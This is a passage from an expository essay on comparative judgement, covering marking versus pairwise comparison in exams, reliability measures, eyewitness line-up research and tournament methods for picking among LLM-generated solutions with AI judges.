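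Two markers' rank orders correlated at only about 0.53 on average, while the comparisons had an internal reliability of about 0.88. However, each answer had appeared in 23 to 27 comparisons. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of seven marks that correlate at 0.53 has a reliability of about 0.89, so with enough markers, marking is about as reliable as the comparisons were.

The order from comparisons correlated at 0.84 to 0.86 with the order from average marks. If the two methods measured exactly the same quality, the expected correlation would be the square root of the product of their reliabilities, √(0.88 × 0.89), or about 0.88. They were therefore measuring nearly the same thing. Comparisons, average marks and putting all 60 answers in order also predicted the students' marks on another history paper about equally well.

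Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tested the explanation more directly. They had 150 GCSE English essays that 17 examiners had each marked and that 16 other examiners had compared in random pairs. They replaced every real comparison with one derived from marks. For example, if the first judge had compared essays 131 and 20, they took the first marker's marks for those two essays and counted the one with the higher mark as the winner. They broke ties at random, and analysed the real and derived comparisons in the same way.

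To see which scores were most informative, the researchers checked how well each set predicted the same students' results in English coursework and English literature. In the table, "adjusted" means that the researchers corrected for how generous each marker was and how widely each marker spread the marks.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
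|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Two marks, adjusted | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons derived from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Real comparisons clearly beat a single mark, but they did no better than the same number of comparisons derived from marks. With 121 to 128 students in each correlation, the small differences between those two rows could easily be due to chance. The examiners who made the real comparisons had marked this exam paper before and the 17 markers had not, so if the test favoured either method, it favoured comparing.

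The result also fits the drift model. Each derived comparison uses two marks from the same marker, so the real comparisons should have done better only if that marker's standard moved a great deal from essay to essay. They did not do better, which suggests that examiners with a mark scheme hold a fairly steady standard. The average of 17 marks predicted the other results best, partly because it keeps the size of the gaps between essays, which a comparison doesn't record.

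Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, compared single judgements with single decisions based on marks, so that the number of judgements could not affect the result. For each pair of scripts in 20 data sets, Gill noted which script the judge preferred and which had the higher original mark, then checked which decision agreed better with the two students' results on other parts of the same qualification. The marks agreed better in 16 of the 20 data sets, even though the two scripts usually had different markers, whose differences in generosity could affect which mark was higher.

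For mathematics, Gill used the split GCSE paper again, and the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.59 for marks and 0.56 for comparisons. The 20 data sets are also not independent, because several contain parts of others. The other parts of the qualification had their own mark schemes, so marks may predict results on those parts better simply because the mark schemes reward similar things. Gill allows for this possibility and for the simpler one that a quick comparison is less accurate than two careful marks.

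An earlier study by Gill and Bramley found the opposite, that examiners were better at comparing scripts than at judging them singly. They judged the single scripts without a mark scheme, relying on their own idea of what each grade should look like. This result and the one from the pupils who used sliders suggest that comparing helps most when the judge has no external standard, and that a good mark scheme removes most of its advantage.

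### Reliability and validity

The studies so far have reported two kinds of agreement. Reliability is how closely other judges would reproduce the result, and validity is how closely the result matches the quality the assessor wants to measure. Hamilton (2021), in *Comparative Judgement in Undergraduate Mathematics*, gives the example of judges who count the words in each answer. They would agree almost perfectly, but the count would be a poor measure of mathematical understanding.

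The usual measure of reliability in comparative judgement is scale separation reliability. If V is the variance of the scripts' estimated scores and E is the average squared standard error of those scores, it equals

(V − E)/V.

This measure estimates the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between scripts rather than error. If V is 4 and E is 0.48, for example, the result is 0.88. Researchers borrowed the measure from a method for analysing tests, and *Scale separation reliability* cautions against assuming that it means the same thing for comparisons.

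High scale separation reliability does not show that the judges are right. Hamilton describes a study by Jones and Alcock in which three groups compared mathematics undergraduates' answers to a calculus question: the undergraduates themselves, a panel of mathematicians, and nine social science students who had studied no mathematics beyond GCSE. The social science students had the highest reliability, 0.97, against 0.93 and 0.89 for two halves of the expert panel. But their scores correlated at only 0.64 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.77 for the mathematics undergraduates. The social science students may have been agreeing about irrelevant features such as length or neatness.

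The measure can also be too high because of how the software chooses the pairs. In adaptive comparative judgement, the software uses the results so far to pick the next pair, often two scripts with similar scores, since their order is the most uncertain. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* summarises Tom Bramley's work on the very high reliabilities that users of this method reported. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) recounts his simulations, which showed that adaptive pairing can inflate reliability substantially.

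For example, a script may win its first few comparisons by luck. The software then pairs it with other early winners, so another win counts as beating a strong script and raises its score even more. Scripts with early bad luck sink in the same way. The software rarely pairs lucky winners with unlucky losers, although those comparisons would expose the mistake. The scores spread out, V grows, and the formula treats much of the false spread as real.

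A third group of examiners compared the 150 English essays in adaptive pairs, which provides a check on real data. The scale separation reliability was 0.97 for adaptive pairs and 0.72 for random ones. However, the adaptive scores predicted the students' other results slightly less well, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.58 against 0.57 and 0.61. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), adaptive pairing can also affect the order of the scripts, and current statistical corrections do not remove the bias. The software company Digital Assess has since made its pairing less adaptive, and its competitor No More Marking has gone back to random pairs.

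Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, list a second common measure, split-halves reliability. Researchers divide the judges into two groups, calculate a set of scores from each, and check how well the two sets agree. If each group has its own pairs, luck in one group does not carry over to the other. The correlation of 0.87 between the two groups who judged GCSE mathematics scripts is a split-halves reliability. It is more trustworthy than the scale separation reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.93 from the same study, which used adaptive software.

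Neither measure can detect a bias that all the judges share. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* describes an experiment in which researchers altered scripts without changing their marks. When they replaced wrong answers with blanks, which also earn no marks, judges gave the scripts lower scores on average. Crossings-out and poor spelling made no detectable difference.

In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, researchers at the exam board AQA object to the idea that comparative judgement is "intrinsically valid" because experts do the judging. Some of the researchers they criticised agreed, replying on a Loughborough University blog that they had never believed this and that every new method needs an empirical test of its validity.

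### Time and type of question

Benton and Gallacher estimate that comparing two English essays took 3.5 minutes and marking one took about 7. Because each comparison covers two essays, comparing produced judgements of essays about four times as fast, but it needed many more of them. In their study, comparing took about as long overall as marking every essay three times, and predicted other results only about as well as marking every essay twice.

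Holmes and colleagues reached a more favourable estimate by working out how few comparisons would have been enough. For one history question, about four comparisons per answer predicted results on the other paper as well as one marker did, and took 10.5 minutes per answer. Five comparisons did as well as two markers and took 12.5 minutes. They put marking at up to 15 minutes per answer, or 30 for two markers, but they had not timed marking and based this on the time taken to put answers in order. The statistical model was also close to failing with so few comparisons, so a real exam would need a safety margin.

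Comparing long scripts takes a lot of time. The 23 judges of the GCSE mathematics papers worked for about 100 minutes each, a total of more than two hours of judging time for each of the 18 scripts, even with pages skipped. Hamilton mentions another study in which judges were expected to compare 50 pairs of 11-page mathematics papers an hour. That allows 72 seconds for the 22 pages in each pair, and Hamilton doubts that anyone could do it properly.

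Comparisons tend to reproduce marks best where the marks are already reliable. Holmes and colleagues cite correlations between comparison results and marks of 0.91 to 0.95 for biology papers, 0.63 for a geography essay and 0.54 for English literature papers. Two markers of the same essay often agree no better than the lower figures, so those figures do not necessarily mean that comparison fails on essays. For a paper of short questions with definite answers, though, comparison adds little to a mark scheme.

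The case for comparison is stronger when a task is short and open-ended and a mark scheme would be hard to write. One exam writer in the study by Jones and colleagues had seen a draft question rejected as "too open and unmarkable", and thought comparative judgement would allow much richer questions. Even then, it helps if the answers vary along a single dimension. The calculus question in Jones and Alcock's study asked about limits, continuity and partial derivatives. Some judges wondered how to compare an answer that was correct on the first two but left out the third with one that covered all three but made small mistakes. Without a mark scheme that sets in advance how much each part is worth, each judge has to decide this again for every pair.

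## What happens when every candidate is wrong, or several are right?

The better of two answers may still be wrong. This is a bigger problem for someone who intends to use the winning answer than for an exam board that wants to rank students.

Suppose each solution to a problem is correct with probability q, independently of the others. Both solutions in a pair are then correct with probability q², both are wrong with probability (1 − q)², and exactly one is correct with probability 2q(1 − q). If the judge must name a winner, the choice means something different in each case.

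| Pair | Share if q = 0.05 | Share if q = 0.5 | Share if q = 0.95 | Result of a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.25% | 25% | 90.25% | The winner is correct, but so is the loser |
| One correct | 9.5% | 50% | 9.5% | The winner is correct if the judge is right |
| Both wrong | 90.25% | 25% | 0.25% | The winner is wrong |

Only pairs with exactly one correct solution can help identify which solutions are correct. They make up at most half of all pairs, when each solution has a 50% chance of being correct, and 9.5% when that chance is 5% or 95%. In the other pairs, the judge may still pick the more elegant of two correct solutions or the wrong one with fewer mistakes. Those choices are useful for ranking, but a list of wins and losses doesn't show whether a pair contained two correct solutions, one or none.

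Suppose the judge picks the correct solution in 90% of pairs that have exactly one. On a hard problem, where only 5% of candidates are correct (q = 0.05), the winner of a random pair is correct 8.8% of the time. That beats the 5% from picking at random, but 91% of winners are still wrong. On an easy problem, with q = 0.95, 91% of losers are correct. Treating winners as correct and losers as wrong would therefore mislabel most winners on the hard problem and most losers on the easy one.

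Applying the formula to an average success rate can overstate the share of informative pairs. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. Both solutions in a pair answer the same problem, so only 9.5% of pairs are informative, while the formula gives 50% for the model's average success rate of 50%. In general, the formula overstates the share by twice the variance between problems of q, the success rate on a given problem.

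Adding candidates makes it more likely that at least one is correct. But when q is 0.05, eight solutions are all wrong 66% of the time, and even a judge who compares them perfectly will then return a wrong one.

### Witnesses who pick the closest match

Police line-ups are a well-studied human version of this problem. The police show a witness the suspect among several fillers, whom they know to be innocent. If the suspect is innocent too, every candidate is wrong. Researchers can stage a crime, so they know who the culprit is, and then include him in the line-up or leave him out.

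In real cases, DNA sometimes settles the question years later. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), DNA tests have cleared more than 375 convicted people in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about 70% of those convictions. One of those cleared was Uriah Courtney, who had been convicted of a sexual assault and sentenced to life. When the victim first saw his photograph, she told police that it was "most similar" to her attacker and put her confidence at 60%. Witnesses had described a man with a goatee, but only two of the five fillers had facial hair. By the trial, the victim was certain. Courtney served eight years before DNA pointed to another man.

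The psychologist Gary Wells (1984), in *Psychology of Lineup Identifications*, argued that witnesses tend to choose the person in the line-up who looks most like the culprit. This works when the culprit is there, but when he is absent, witnesses may choose an innocent person who looks more like him than the others do.

*Eyewitness Identification Procedures* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998) describes a test of this idea with 200 witnesses to a staged crime. Some saw six photographs, including the culprit's. Others saw the same set with the culprit's photograph removed and not replaced. The researchers told everyone that the culprit might or might not be there.

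When the culprit was in the lineup, 54% of witnesses picked him, 25% picked someone else and 21% picked nobody. If the 54% had truly recognised him, about 75% of the witnesses shown the lineup without him should have picked nobody (the 21% plus the 54%). Only 32% did. Many of the others picked the same filler, whose share grew from 13% to 38%.

This result does not prove that the witnesses were comparing faces with each other. *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition* describes how Clark and Gronlund fitted the same data with a model in which witnesses make absolute judgements. Suppose a witness accepts any face whose match to memory is above 1, and picks the best match if several qualify. The culprit's match is 2.5 and one filler's is 1.3. The witness picks the culprit if he is there and the filler if he is not, even though each face has to meet a fixed standard.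 On this account, the witness errs by setting the standard too low.

Witnesses who compare faces can also decline to choose. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* describes a relative rule based on the gap between the best match and the next best. Under this rule, a witness who sees several equally poor matches picks nobody. The rule makes sense for a line-up, which has at most one culprit, but it would work badly for solutions to a problem, because it would pick neither of two equally good correct solutions.

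### One face at a time, or all together

In a simultaneous line-up, the witness sees all the faces at once. In 1985, Lindsay and Wells tested a sequential line-up, in which the witness sees one face at a time and says yes or no before seeing the next. The original procedure stops at the first yes. A witness who does not know whether a better match is still to come should have to rely more on absolute judgement.

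In early experiments, witnesses using the new procedure picked significantly fewer innocent suspects and only slightly fewer culprits. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found the same pattern. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) reports that police in Canada, the United Kingdom and about 30% of US jurisdictions adopted some version of the procedure.

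Many of these studies measured performance by the diagnosticity ratio, which is the rate of correct identifications divided by the rate at which witnesses pick an innocent suspect. But witnesses can raise this ratio just by being more cautious. When the earlier yes/no judge with a d′ of 1 raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 1.5, the ratio goes from 2.2 to 4.6. The judge is no better at telling correct candidates from wrong ones, and now misses most of the correct ones.

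The psychologists John Wixted and Laura Mickes argued for using receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves instead. Researchers first count only the identifications that witnesses made with high confidence, then add the less confident ones in stages. At each stage they plot the rate of correct identifications against the rate of false ones. The better procedure gives more correct identifications for the same rate of false ones. Several studies using this method found that simultaneous line-ups did better.

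To explain this, Wixted and Mickes proposed in 2014 that seeing the faces together helps witnesses notice features that all the faces share, such as hair colour (summarised in *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*). Shared features can't identify the culprit, so witnesses can ignore them and concentrate on the ones that differ. If this is right, comparing the faces improves the evidence itself as well as how witnesses use it.

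Learning to ignore what two solutions have in common could help a judge compare them, by drawing attention to the step where they diverge. It could also do harm if both solutions are wrong for the same reason, because the judge would ignore the mistake they share.

The US National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to prefer either procedure. It considered ROC curves an improvement on the diagnosticity ratio, though with shortcomings of their own. It also noted that more cautious witnesses identify fewer guilty suspects, and advised police to be careful about changing their procedures.

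One of those shortcomings directly affects this comparison. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* reports simulations in which witnesses had equally good memories under both procedures but produced different curves. If a sequential line-up stops at the first yes, a witness with a low standard for saying yes often accepts a filler before the culprit appears. A witness who says yes to everyone will identify the culprit only when he comes first, which happens one time in six.

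Kaesler and colleagues therefore used a separate statistical model of each procedure to estimate how well witnesses could tell the culprit from other people. They re-analysed an older collection of studies and eight recent ones, and ran an experiment with 589 people. They found little or no difference, though they acknowledged that they might have missed a small one. But witnesses in sequential line-ups tended to want stronger evidence before choosing anyone.

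The most recent large comparison favours simultaneous line-ups. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) re-analysed an online experiment by Ayala and colleagues in which 6,230 people watched a simulated crime from one of five distances. In the sequential line-ups, participants saw every face even if they had already identified someone. The estimated d′ was 1.96 for simultaneous line-ups and 1.69 for sequential ones, a difference far too large to be chance with that many participants. More than half of studies with 589 people would fail to detect a difference of that size.

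The table gives the percentages of witnesses in the two experiments who made each choice, calculated from the published counts.

| Experiment and procedure | Culprit present: picked him | Culprit present: picked a filler | Culprit present: picked nobody | Culprit absent: picked someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaesler and colleagues, simultaneous | 71% | 15% | 14% | 57% |
| Kaesler and colleagues, sequential, stopping at first yes | 58% | 16% | 25% | 43% |
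| Ayala and colleagues, simultaneous | 64% | 15% | 20% | 40% |
| Ayala and colleagues, sequential, showing every face | 56% | 19% | 25% | 42% |

In the first experiment, sequential line-ups reduced correct and false choices by similar amounts, as would happen if witnesses were more cautious. In the second, they reduced only correct choices. The last column counts every choice from a line-up without the culprit. In a fair line-up of six, about one in six of those choices would be of an innocent suspect, and the police would know the rest were mistakes.

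Wixted and Mickes found a similar advantage for simultaneous line-ups in Houston police records of 348 real witnesses, although they had to estimate guilt with a model. The model implied that 65% of the suspects were innocent, so every candidate was wrong in most of those line-ups. Picking a filler is an error whatever the model, because fillers are innocent, and witnesses did this in 26% of simultaneous line-ups and 35% of sequential ones.

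Specialists still disagree about whether witnesses should see the faces in a line-up together or one at a time. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* notes that ROC studies have found simultaneous line-ups to be as good as sequential ones or better. *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research* (2024), a survey, found that experts may once have favoured sequential line-ups but are now divided. The case for simultaneous line-ups looks somewhat stronger, at least when witnesses in the sequential version see every face. In both formats, however, about four in ten witnesses or more picked someone when the culprit was absent, so preventing side-by-side comparison does not solve the problem of a line-up with no right answer.

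### Letting the judge choose neither

Kaesler and colleagues describe a line-up as two questions, whether the culprit is there and, if so, which person he is. A forced choice covers only the second. The simplest remedy is to let the judge answer "neither".

Wells and colleagues describe an experiment by Malpass and Devine in which some witnesses had reason to believe that the culprit was in the line-up, and their form had no "none of the above" option. When the culprit was absent, 78% of them picked someone. Among witnesses who had that option and a warning that he might be absent, 33% did. When the culprit was present, 87% of the warned witnesses still identified him. Because the warning and the form changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed. In the experiment that removed the culprit's photograph, 68% of witnesses chose someone despite a warning, so permission to reject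 everyone is sometimes not enough to prevent a wrong choice.

A judge comparing two solutions needs separate options for "both correct" and "both wrong". A tie could mean either, and allowing ties does not catch every pair of wrong solutions, because a judge may reasonably prefer a proof with one false step to a proof with five.

A judge that can answer "both" or "neither" has to decide whether each solution meets a standard. This brings back the problems of absolute judgement that comparison was meant to avoid, including drift and badly placed cut-offs. A "neither" option also doesn't help if the judge doesn't use it, and some AI judges rarely declare a tie.

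### Adding an item whose quality is known

An anchor is an item of known quality that the judge compares with the candidates. A borderline anchor, one that only just deserves to pass, gives Bradley-Terry scores the zero point they lack, because any candidate that scores above it should also pass. A known correct solution is often easier to find than a borderline one. Pairing it with a candidate gives an informative pair, one with exactly one correct member, whenever the candidate is wrong. If q is the chance that a candidate is correct, this changes the share of informative pairs from 2q(1 − q) to 1 − q. With q at 0.05, the share rises from 9.5% to 95%. For easy problems, a known wrong solution has the same effect.

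Suppose again that the judge is right in 90% of informative pairs, and picks at random when both solutions are correct. If q is 0.05, a candidate that beats a correct anchor has a 21% chance of being correct, compared with 8.8% for the winner of a random pair. This is a clear improvement, but the candidate is still probably wrong. On an easy problem, losing to a correct anchor is only weak evidence that a candidate is wrong, because both are probably correct.

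Anyone who already has a correct solution to use as an anchor may not need another solution, except to mark students' work or train a model. An anchor from a different problem avoids this, but then the judge has to allow for how hard each problem is, which the GCSE mathematics examiners only partly managed. For proofs, a borderline anchor may not exist, since one false step can be enough to make a proof fail.

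The fillers in a line-up are anchors that the police know to be wrong, so they can tell that a witness who picks one has made a mistake. They couldn't tell this from the pick alone if everyone in the line-up were a suspect. More fillers protect innocent suspects better but make guilty ones harder to identify, according to *A meta-analysis of lineup size effects on eyewitness identification*, which pooled 14 experiments with 17,088 participants. Fillers also have to be plausible. Wells and colleagues report that witnesses picked an innocent person far more often, and with more confidence, when nobody else in the line-up fitted the description.

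Items known to be wrong can test the judge as well. In the 1984 experiment, Wells staged the theft of a video game in front of 192 students, who believed the theft was real. Half of them first saw a blank line-up, which contained only people known to be innocent, after a warning that the thief might not be in it. The students who picked nobody from it were less likely to make a false identification from the next line-up than those who had picked someone or those who had not seen a blank line-up. A similar test for a judge of proofs would present two wrong proofs and the option to reject both.

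Distractor features can still affect comparisons with an anchor. A confidently worded wrong solution may beat a hesitantly worded correct anchor, and the win will look like evidence that the wrong solution is correct.

### Checking the winner

The judge can also compare all the candidates and then make an absolute judgement of the winner alone. The model that Wixted and Mickes fitted to both sets of witnesses works this way. The witness finds the face that best matches their memory and identifies that person only if the match is above a cut-off.

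A check on the winner can reject a whole set of wrong candidates, which comparing them cannot do. But it is less strict than the same check on a randomly chosen candidate, because the winner is the candidate most likely to pass. If f is the chance that one wrong candidate passes, and the judge uses the same impressions for comparing and checking, the winner of N independent wrong candidates passes with probability

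1 − (1 − f)^N.

In the experiment by Ayala and colleagues, the estimated cut-off for simultaneous line-ups was 1.41. A single wrong face would exceed it about 8% of the time. With six wrong faces, the formula gives a 39% chance that at least one exceeds it, close to the 40% of witnesses who picked someone. With the same cut-off, the chance would be 48% for eight wrong solutions and over 99% for 64.

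Raising the cut-off to 2.32 would bring the figure for eight solutions back down to 8%. But at the estimated d′ of 1.96, the chance that a correct solution passes would fall from 71% to 36%. The witnesses' confidence shows the same trade-off. Among witnesses who picked someone from a simultaneous line-up, those with a confidence of 60 or less out of 100 were right 33% of the time, and those with 90 or more were right 86% of the time. These figures count fillers as wrong answers, and the culprit was present in about half of the line-ups. When the culprit was present, only 30% of witnesses identified him with a confidence of 90 or more.

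The false positive rate grows with the number of candidates because the same errors affect both the comparison and the check. If their errors are independent, the rate stays at f for any number of candidates. A judge who rereads a proof for its overall impression is likely to repeat the original mistake. Someone else who checks each step, or a program that tests the answer on new cases, has a better chance of catching it. Even these checks are sometimes wrong, and strong AI judges do accept some wrong proofs. When the check correctly rejects the winner, the other candidates may all be wrong too, and new ones may be needed.

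## How are many comparisons turned into one chosen answer?

A judge who compares solutions two at a time needs a procedure for turning the results into one winner. Most of these procedures come from sport, and they differ in how many comparisons they need and how much one wrong verdict can affect the final choice.

In a knockout, the candidates meet in random pairs, the loser of each match drops out, and the winners meet each other until only one is left. One wrong verdict can therefore eliminate a correct solution. Every match removes one candidate, so N candidates need N − 1 matches. Eight candidates need seven matches, with four in the first round, two in the second and one in the final.

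A full round robin compares every candidate with every other and chooses the one with the most wins. A correct solution can lose a comparison and still be chosen, but N candidates require N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, a number that grows roughly with the square of N.

In a Swiss tournament, no candidate drops out, and each round pairs candidates with the same record. With eight candidates and three rounds, exactly one candidate wins all three matches, and the same candidate would have won a knockout with the same draw. The five matches beyond those in a knockout only rank the other candidates. A candidate with one loss needs at least a fourth round to catch up. Double elimination removes a candidate only after two losses, so a candidate can lose once and still win.

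| Format | Matches for N candidates | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | N − 1 | 7 | 63 |
| Swiss | (N/2) · log₂N | 12 | 192 |
| Double elimination | 2N − 2 or 2N − 1 | 14 or 15 | 126 or 127 |
| Round robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 2,016 |

The choice among formats that use fewer comparisons may not matter much. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, tested three of them on 300 problems in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to complete a chess move with a legal square. With eight candidates per problem, accuracy was 70.0% for knockout, 70.3% for Swiss and 72.3% for double elimination. The largest gap is seven problems, which may well be due to chance.

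### Fitting scores to an incomplete set of matches

A Bradley-Terry fit can use any set of matches, as long as they connect all the candidates. Let W_ij be the number of times candidate i beat candidate j, and β_i the score of candidate i. The fit finds the scores that make the results most probable, by maximising

Σ W_ij · ln(1/(1 + exp(β_j − β_i)))

over all ordered pairs. At the best fit, each candidate's expected number of wins equals its actual number. After a full round robin, the fit therefore ranks candidates just as a count of wins would. It becomes useful when candidates have met different opponents, because it gives more credit for beating strong ones.

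Suppose the judge compares A, B, C and D with each other, and E, F, G and H with each other, but never compares candidates across the two groups. Each candidate's score is then relative only to its own group, so nobody can tell from these results whether A is better than E. Linking all eight candidates, directly or indirectly, takes at least seven comparisons, the same number as a knockout tournament.

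Even a connected set of matches may not give finite scores. If only one match links two groups of candidates, and D beats E in it, the results become more probable the further D's group is placed above E's, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Scores are finite only if each group has at least one win over the other for every way of splitting the candidates into two groups. A knockout with one vote per match never meets this condition, because nobody has beaten the winner. A common remedy is to penalise very large scores.

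### Eight candidates, one correct

Suppose one of eight solutions is correct, and the judge picks it in 80% of its matches. The correct solution must win three matches to win the knockout, so its probability of being chosen is 0.8³, or 0.51. The 80% figure is realistic, because Guan and Du's panels of AI verifiers picked a correct solution over an incorrect one in 78% to 92% of matches on mathematics, hard multiple-choice questions and chess.

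Taking more votes per match makes the correct solution more likely to survive. If three independent votes decide each match, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.896, and the correct solution survives with probability 0.72. With five votes, these probabilities rise to 0.94 and 0.84.

A round robin uses its matches less efficiently here because only seven of the 28 involve the correct solution. The other 21 each give a win to a wrong solution. If the judge chooses at random between wrong solutions, and a random draw settles ties for first place, the correct solution comes first with probability 0.65.

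Now suppose the judge checks each solution once, accepting 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and then picks at random among those it accepted. The chance of picking the correct one is

0.8 · (1 − 0.8⁸)/(8 · 0.2) ≈ 0.42.

The 0.8 at the front is the chance that the correct solution passes. The rest is the average of 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of wrong solutions that also pass.

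The knockout's 0.51 is higher, although its individual judgements are no more accurate. As the earlier calculation showed, two separate verdicts, with a coin toss when they match, also order a pair correctly 80% of the time. The knockout requires 14 solution readings, two in each of seven matches, while the separate checks require only eight.

Extra reading helps the checks even more. If the judge checks every solution twice and picks at random among those with the most acceptances, the chance of success is 0.64. If it rechecks only the solutions that passed the first check, the chance is nearly as high, with about ten readings.

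| Procedure | Solutions read | Chance of choosing the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| One check each | 8 | 0.42 |
| Second check only after a pass | about 10 | 0.63 |
| Knockout, one vote per match | 14 | 0.51 |
| Two checks each | 16 | 0.64 |
| Three checks each | 24 | 0.77 |
| Knockout, three votes per match | 42 | 0.72 |
| Round robin, one vote per match | 56 | 0.65 |
| Knockout, five votes per match | 70 | 0.84 |

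These figures assume that repeated judgements are independent, and that a direct comparison is no more accurate than two separate verdicts. The second assumption puts comparison at a disadvantage. Under the signal detection model, a judge whose checks are right 80% of the time has a d′ of 1.68 and would be right in 88% of direct comparisons. A knockout would then succeed with probability 0.69, which is higher than the probability from checking each solution twice. But if the same judge scored each solution once on a fine scale, with a consistent standard, the correct one would score highest with probability 0.61, and this would take only eight readings.

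The two methods can also be combined within a match. In Liu, Yao and colleagues' *PairJudge RM* (2025), a model reads two solutions together but gives each its own verdict of correct or incorrect. The tournament pairs only solutions with different final answers, which avoids matches that can't affect the answer. If the model judges both solutions correct, one advances at random. If it judges both incorrect, both drop out, so the tournament can end with no winner.

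### A guarantee for the knockout

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, proved that a knockout can be made as reliable as anyone likes, under two assumptions about the problem at hand. Each solution the model generates must have at least some chance p_gen of being correct. And for every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, the judge must pick the correct one with a probability of at least p_comp, which is above one half. With N candidates and K independent votes per match,

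P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂N⌉ · exp(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²),

where ⌈log₂N⌉ is the number of rounds. The first term is the chance that all N candidates are wrong, and the second limits the chance that wrong verdicts eliminate the correct ones. More candidates shrink the first term and more votes shrink the second.

If p_gen is 0.05 and p_comp is 0.8, the formula guarantees at least a 95% chance of success with 74 candidates and 32 votes per match, which takes about 2,400 calls to the model. The bound is conservative, so fewer calls would probably be enough.

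One vote per match is also enough if there are enough candidates. If each candidate in a round is correct with probability q, and the judge picks correct over incorrect with probability p, the winner of a match is correct with probability

q² + 2q(1 − q)p = q + (2p − 1)q(1 − q).

This is greater than q whenever p is above one half and q is between 0 and 1. If q starts at 0.05 and p is 0.8, the winner is correct 19% of the time with eight candidates, 54% with 64 and 96% with 1,024.

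The assumptions don't hold for every problem. Chen and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They selected the questions where some but not all candidate answers were correct and the judge seemed to compare answers better than chance. On those questions, accuracy rose from 55% to 80% as they added candidates, then levelled off.

### Errors that recur

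More votes help only if the judge doesn't keep making the same mistake. Suppose the judge gives the same verdict every time it compares a particular pair, and this verdict is right for 80% of pairs. The knockout with eight candidates then succeeds 51% of the time, whether each match has one vote or 500. For the other 20% of pairs, p_comp is zero, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, studied how well items can be sorted when each pair gets only one answer, which may be wrong. If a judge can repeat a question and get a fresh answer, a number of comparisons proportional to N log N is enough to find the true order of N items with high probability. Without fresh answers, no method can reliably find the true order of a long list, because only one unreliable verdict directly compares each item with its neighbour. With high probability,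 though, the order that best fits the verdicts puts no item out of place by more than a constant multiple of log N. That is good enough for a rough ranking, but it could still put a wrong solution first.

Comparing a candidate with new opponents can help even when repeating votes on the same pair doesn't. The round robin compares each pair only once, so its success rate of 0.65 holds even if every error would recur when the same pair was compared again, provided that errors on different pairs are independent. Adding new candidates to a knockout helps for the same reason.

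Neither remedy works when the errors have a common cause. Suppose 5% of solutions contain a mistake so persuasive that they beat any solution without one. A set of eight candidates has a 34% chance of including at least one such solution, and a set of 64 has a 96% chance. The knockout returns a persuasive wrong solution whenever the set includes one, so generating more candidates makes the result worse.

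Chen and colleagues also propose a league, in which each candidate meets several random opponents and the one with the highest win rate is chosen as the answer. Some correct solutions must have a higher average win rate than every incorrect one, but the league tolerates some recurring errors, because those correct solutions can lose to a particular wrong solution every time. With 16 candidates, accuracy levelled off once each had met about four or five opponents. The league still fails if a wrong solution beats nearly every other candidate.

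Real AI judges may repeat many of their errors when asked about the same match again. Guan and Du found that asking the same judge five times per match instead of once raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points.

### Circular preferences

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If two of them are compared first and the winner is compared with the third, the third always wins, so the order of comparisons decides the result. A Bradley-Terry fit does not show this cycle. If the judge makes each of these choices three times out of four, every candidate wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score.

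Noise alone can produce circles. A judge who tosses a coin for every pair produces a circle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of results are circular. A judge who has a definite order in mind but has an independent 20% chance of getting each pair wrong produces a circle in 16% of triples.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the rate of circles among answers by three AI models to the same instruction. It was 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, close to what coin-tossing would give, and 4% to 8% for the stronger GPT-4-Turbo, with the highest figure when the three models were of similar quality. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, found 639 circles in 82,160 triples (0.8%) for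 Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

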